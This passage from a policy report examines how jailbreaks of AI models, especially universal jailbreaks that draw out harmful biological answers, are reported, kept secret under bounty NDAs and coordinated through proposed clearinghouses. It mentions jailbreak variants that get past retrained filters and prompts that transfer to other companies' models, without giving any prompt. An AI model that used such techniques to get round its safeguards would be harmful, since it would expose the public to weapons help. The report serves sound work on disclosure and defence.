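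If how much a developer discloses depends on the result, it may also be tempted to decide afterwards which tests count. It could reduce this temptation by deciding before testing what it will publish for each outcome, and by publishing a hash of its list of planned methods. If it later claimed that the model lacked the ability, it could show the list to an auditor, who would check that the developer had tried every method on it and not left out any that worked.

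## Who decides what is disclosed, and to whom?

An auditor who checks a developer's list of planned methods sees only what the developer agrees to show. In most contests to elicit hazardous capabilities, the developer also decides what everyone else may see, because entrants sign a contract that gives it that power. An independent body, a government or whoever found the method could decide instead.

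### Four possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows best | What it gains from silence | What it gains from publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | How the method works and how hard it was to find | A bounty, or the price of a private sale | Reputation, and pressure on a slow developer |
| Developer | How its safeguards work and when a repair will be ready | A better reputation and less risk of lawsuits | Credit for openness, or attention for a powerful model |
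| Independent body | Whether the method works on several companies' models | No blame if someone misuses the method | Proof that its work is useful |
| Government | Secret intelligence about likely attackers | Possible use of the method by its own agencies | Support for decisive action |

People who discover a method know it well, but they often can't tell whether the model's answers are correct, and checking may require a virologist. They also decide separately whether to publish, which makes a mistake more likely, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people find the same dangerous method, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, while a single body with the same error rate would have a 10% chance of publishing it.

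Only the developer of a hosted model can fix a jailbreak, so it has to be told. That is a good reason to tell the developer first, but not to let it decide who else is told. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, which gives these companies a motive to play down a successful attack. Legal scholars have also warned that a record of a model's risks could later help someone prove the developer negligent, so a company might prefer not to answer a report at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that this explains any particular company's silence, but they note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it later retreated from that position.

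An independent body has no product to defend, but it would probably depend on the developers for money and access to their models, so it might hesitate to embarrass them.

A government can act against a developer that ignores a warning, but it may act on disputed evidence. Techzine's *Fix this code* reports that Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who criticised the suspension of Fable 5, said she was the only outside expert to have read the report behind it.

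### The terms of Anthropic's biology bounty

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted participants get a free version of Anthropic's latest model with the current filters and can submit reports at any time. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric and pays at its own discretion.

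Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal any jailbreak ("even resolved ones"), the question set, details of the filters, information about the models, or the names of other participants. The terms give no end date for these restrictions. Anthropic, however, may use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. Anthropic therefore decides when a participant's discovery becomes public.

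The only reason Anthropic gives in the terms is that the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality, which does little more than restate the rule. There are better reasons for parts of the rule. Publishing a list of dangerous questions could point an attacker towards useful lines of research and would spoil the test. Publishing details of the filters could help someone get past them.

Safety is another reason to keep a jailbreak secret after the repair. A modified version may still get past the retrained filter, as some did in the *Rapid Response* experiment, and the original prompt may still work on another company's model. In describing its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic listed the transfer of unpublished universal jailbreaks as one way an attacker could get sustained help from a model. It considered such transfers unlikely, and strict secrecy makes them harder.

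These reasons justify withholding the exact prompt. They are much weaker reasons to stop a participant from saying, a year after the repair, that the filters failed and the company took three months to fix them. That information would hardly help an attacker, but customers and governments could use it to judge the developer.

### The case against non-disclosure agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed could cause serious harm. But they object that the agreements cover far more than is needed to prevent that harm, and so protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked them why anyone would "sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

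The complaint is strongest when a participant in Anthropic's programme finds a prompt that also works on a competitor's model, because the participant needs Anthropic's consent to warn the competitor. Anthropic might well give it, but the published terms don't require it to reply by any date. The safety case for secrecy can't justify this delay, because the competitor needs the prompt for the same reason Anthropic does.

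The agreements may also drive away skilled testers. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, most comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were critical. Some objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One commenter was interested in the subject but wrote that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away, but any who do have no safe place to report a biological jailbreak.

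Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks has much looser rules. Anyone can submit without signing an agreement, and researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not from the severity of the risk.

They may be right about the motive, but answers about biology also tend to stay dangerous for longer than software exploits. This is a reason to keep those answers, and the prompts that produce them, secret for longer. The difference does not explain why a tester may freely warn a second developer about a cyber jailbreak but not about a biological one.

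### Where testers can report a jailbreak

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) surveyed 264 companies with substantial AI products, which they identified from lists by the market analyst Gartner. They searched policies dating up to August 2025 for each company's rules on reporting security flaws.

The study found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies. Another 40% paid rewards for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% or so gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws or products.

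Only three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, which is copying a company's model by querying it, accepted reports of that. Model extraction threatens the company's own property, whereas a jailbreak may harm people with no connection to the company.

The survey covers the whole industry, so the 36% figure is a poor estimate for the companies whose models could help someone build a weapon. The finding on jailbreaks is based on only eleven policies, some from companies such as Atlassian that are better known for using models than building them. The survey also predates the channel that Anthropic opened for Fable 5.

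Its most useful evidence is the companies' own reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the reporter had not shown enough impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said nobody could reliably reproduce the problem. Two said they could not patch it. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible.

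Google's first point is reasonable in ordinary computer security, where a flaw matters because it lets an attacker harm another user or the company. If a user persuades a chatbot to be rude, that affects only the user. But a terrorist can also get help with a weapon in their own session, so policies written to protect users and company systems tend to leave out the failures that could do the most harm to everyone else.

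A company can also name a reporting route and still not respond. SpaceXAI's bounty refers problems with its models to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper says he used that address for the jailbreak report that drew only an automated reply. Someone at the company may have read the report and acted on it without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

Even a well-connected tester may have little influence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are.

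### A narrower agreement

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed changes that each developer could make immediately. The main one is to limit what a non-disclosure agreement covers.

| Information | Anthropic's biology bounty | The August 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| That the tester took part | Public | Public |
| A general account of the finding | Secret unless Anthropic agrees | Public after a repair or a set period |
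| Full prompts and harmful outputs | Secret unless Anthropic agrees | Secret |
| A warning to another affected developer | No exception in the terms | Allowed |
| A warning to a government | No exception in the terms | Allowed |

The proposal would embargo the general account and place the most dangerous material in custody. A tester could then pressure a slow developer without giving attackers a prompt to paste. Someone would still have to judge how much detail the general account could safely include. The proposal covers only jailbreaks, not methods that improve performance.

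Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for a specialist to predict the grade. A tester who disagreed with a grade could ask an independent expert to review it. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count each such decision in its published statistics. The developer would still make the final decision, but repeated undergrading would be visible.

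If published rules for biology described exactly which answers counted as severe, attackers could use the rules to work out what they need. A developer could publish the criteria but keep the example answers confidential.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask for reporting channels that stay open all year and for developers to share jailbreak data routinely. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a sharing agreement, but outsiders don't know how much members use it, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish this. The agreement lets each member decide what to share, and developers outside the Forum may hear nothing.

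### An independent clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. A tester would prove their identity and submit one report. The clearinghouse would grade the jailbreak under a common standard, and outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were correct. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo.

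Once the embargo ended, the tester could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

If an independent body received testers' reports and passed them to member developers, testers would not need to know whom to contact at each company, and no single developer could keep the others from hearing about a shared weakness. The body's dated notice would also make it harder for a developer to claim later that it never knew. This would give developers a reason to repair the weakness quickly, but it may also discourage them from joining.

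Part of the system already exists. In July 2026, Longpre and other researchers who had called for coordinated flaw reporting released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. They based its design on a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). The same circle had earlier discussed creating a Disclosure Coordination Center with possible partners, according to Myers in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*.

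*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains how the flaw-reporting tool works. Two opening questions sort the report by type, and later questions appear only if relevant. A reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The tool then suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive the report, which it produces in a format their computers can read. Without the tool, someone who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in their separate forms.

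At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review each report sent this way and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. FLARE-AI itself doesn't check whether a jailbreak works, decide how severe it is or make anyone fix it.

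### The risk of theft

A clearinghouse that held working jailbreaks for every major model would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Someone who broke into it could get attacks on all of those models, already graded by severity, whereas a break-in at one developer would yield attacks on only that company's models.

Sending the material to more people makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that receives a prompt had an independent 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, with five recipients and 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, with twelve. The ease of sending a report to everyone at once is therefore a drawback for the most dangerous reports.

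The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting the prompt once the affected developers had confirmed their repairs, and keeping only its hash, the severity grade and the dates. It would then be unable to try the same prompt on later models unless a developer had kept a copy.

The current arrangement isn't secure either, which weakens the objection. Prompts sit on testers' own computers, in company inboxes and on bounty platforms. A well-run clearinghouse could be safer than all of these together. It would have to show this before it collected the most valuable material, perhaps by starting with jailbreaks whose outputs do little damage.

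### The American government's clearinghouse

The United States has set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directed the Treasury and the security agencies to form it within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with industry. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm vulnerabilities, prevent duplicate work and coordinate patches, but the order does not mention jailbreaks.

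The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14. A senior official quoted in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) said a team of government and industry engineers would decide which vulnerabilities were most urgent and fix them. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix flaws. At the launch, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would work with existing programmes at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

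Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

CISA has since decided how the programmes fit together. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle screens incoming reports and removes duplicates, and the ones that qualify become cases in VINCE. But Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* still advises companies to consider how taking part would affect their liability and the confidentiality of what they share.

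VINCE receives reports of software bugs from Gold Eagle and of AI flaws from FLARE-AI. The government could extend its clearinghouse to jailbreaks without building a new system for contacting companies. It would need new experts, though, because people who can confirm a software bug can't necessarily judge an AI's answer about a toxin.

For now, the government learns about jailbreaks mainly through voluntary promises and its own tests. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials could test them. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and the promise doesn't bind anyone else.

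CNAS would give officials a much larger role. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency to jointly run a permanent process. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, and authorise public disclosure.

CNAS's proposal for authorising disclosure could have prevented some of the confusion over Fable 5, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about what the jailbreak had shown. It would also give great power to the National Security Agency, which helps defend American computers but also spies on foreign ones, and might have a use for a method that nobody else knew. CNAS does not explain how a tester could challenge a refusal to authorise disclosure. It would be sensible to add a fixed deadline or an outside reviewer.

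### Legal protection for testers

A tester who expects a lawsuit is unlikely to use a right to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a company's safe harbour may not protect a jailbreaker if the company's security programme excludes jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not.

American federal policy offers partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Testing whether a model gives dangerous biological answers, for example, may not involve a security flaw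 in the usual sense.

The June executive order contains no explicit protection for good-faith research. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which does not necessarily affect someone who tests a model through an ordinary account.

State laws have not filled the gap either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills from seven states and found that none includes a safe harbour for researchers who use a frontier model in good-faith security work. Four of the bills had become law by late August, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They regulate large developers and create no new offences for researchers.

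Disclose.io was mainly concerned with people who use a model to test other systems, not with people who jailbreak the model itself. It expected the laws to affect these testers indirectly. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, even from someone with permission to test the system. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes permitted tests, but a developer could still treat such a test as misuse.

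HackerOne offers a voluntary alternative, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The promise doesn't cover unauthorised research or bind companies that haven't adopted it, and it doesn't release testers from non-disclosure agreements they have already signed.

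The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a right to publish. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign it agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. In return, evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure policy and must not disrupt the service, endanger the public or use their findings to coerce the developer.

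That policy must allow publication within 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a greater systemic risk justifies a longer delay. This is much closer to Transluce's 60-day limit than to an agreement with no end date. But developers do not have to sign the code, and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

It is also unclear how far the code would help someone in a biology bounty. A developer might argue that contest entrants are not the independent evaluators the code refers to. Even if they are, a working biological jailbreak is an obvious candidate for the systemic-risk exception. The exception is reasonable for the prompt and the answers, but a developer could also use it to delay a bare statement that its safeguards had failed. Each developer writes its own disclosure policy, so it would probably be the first to decide whether the exception applied.
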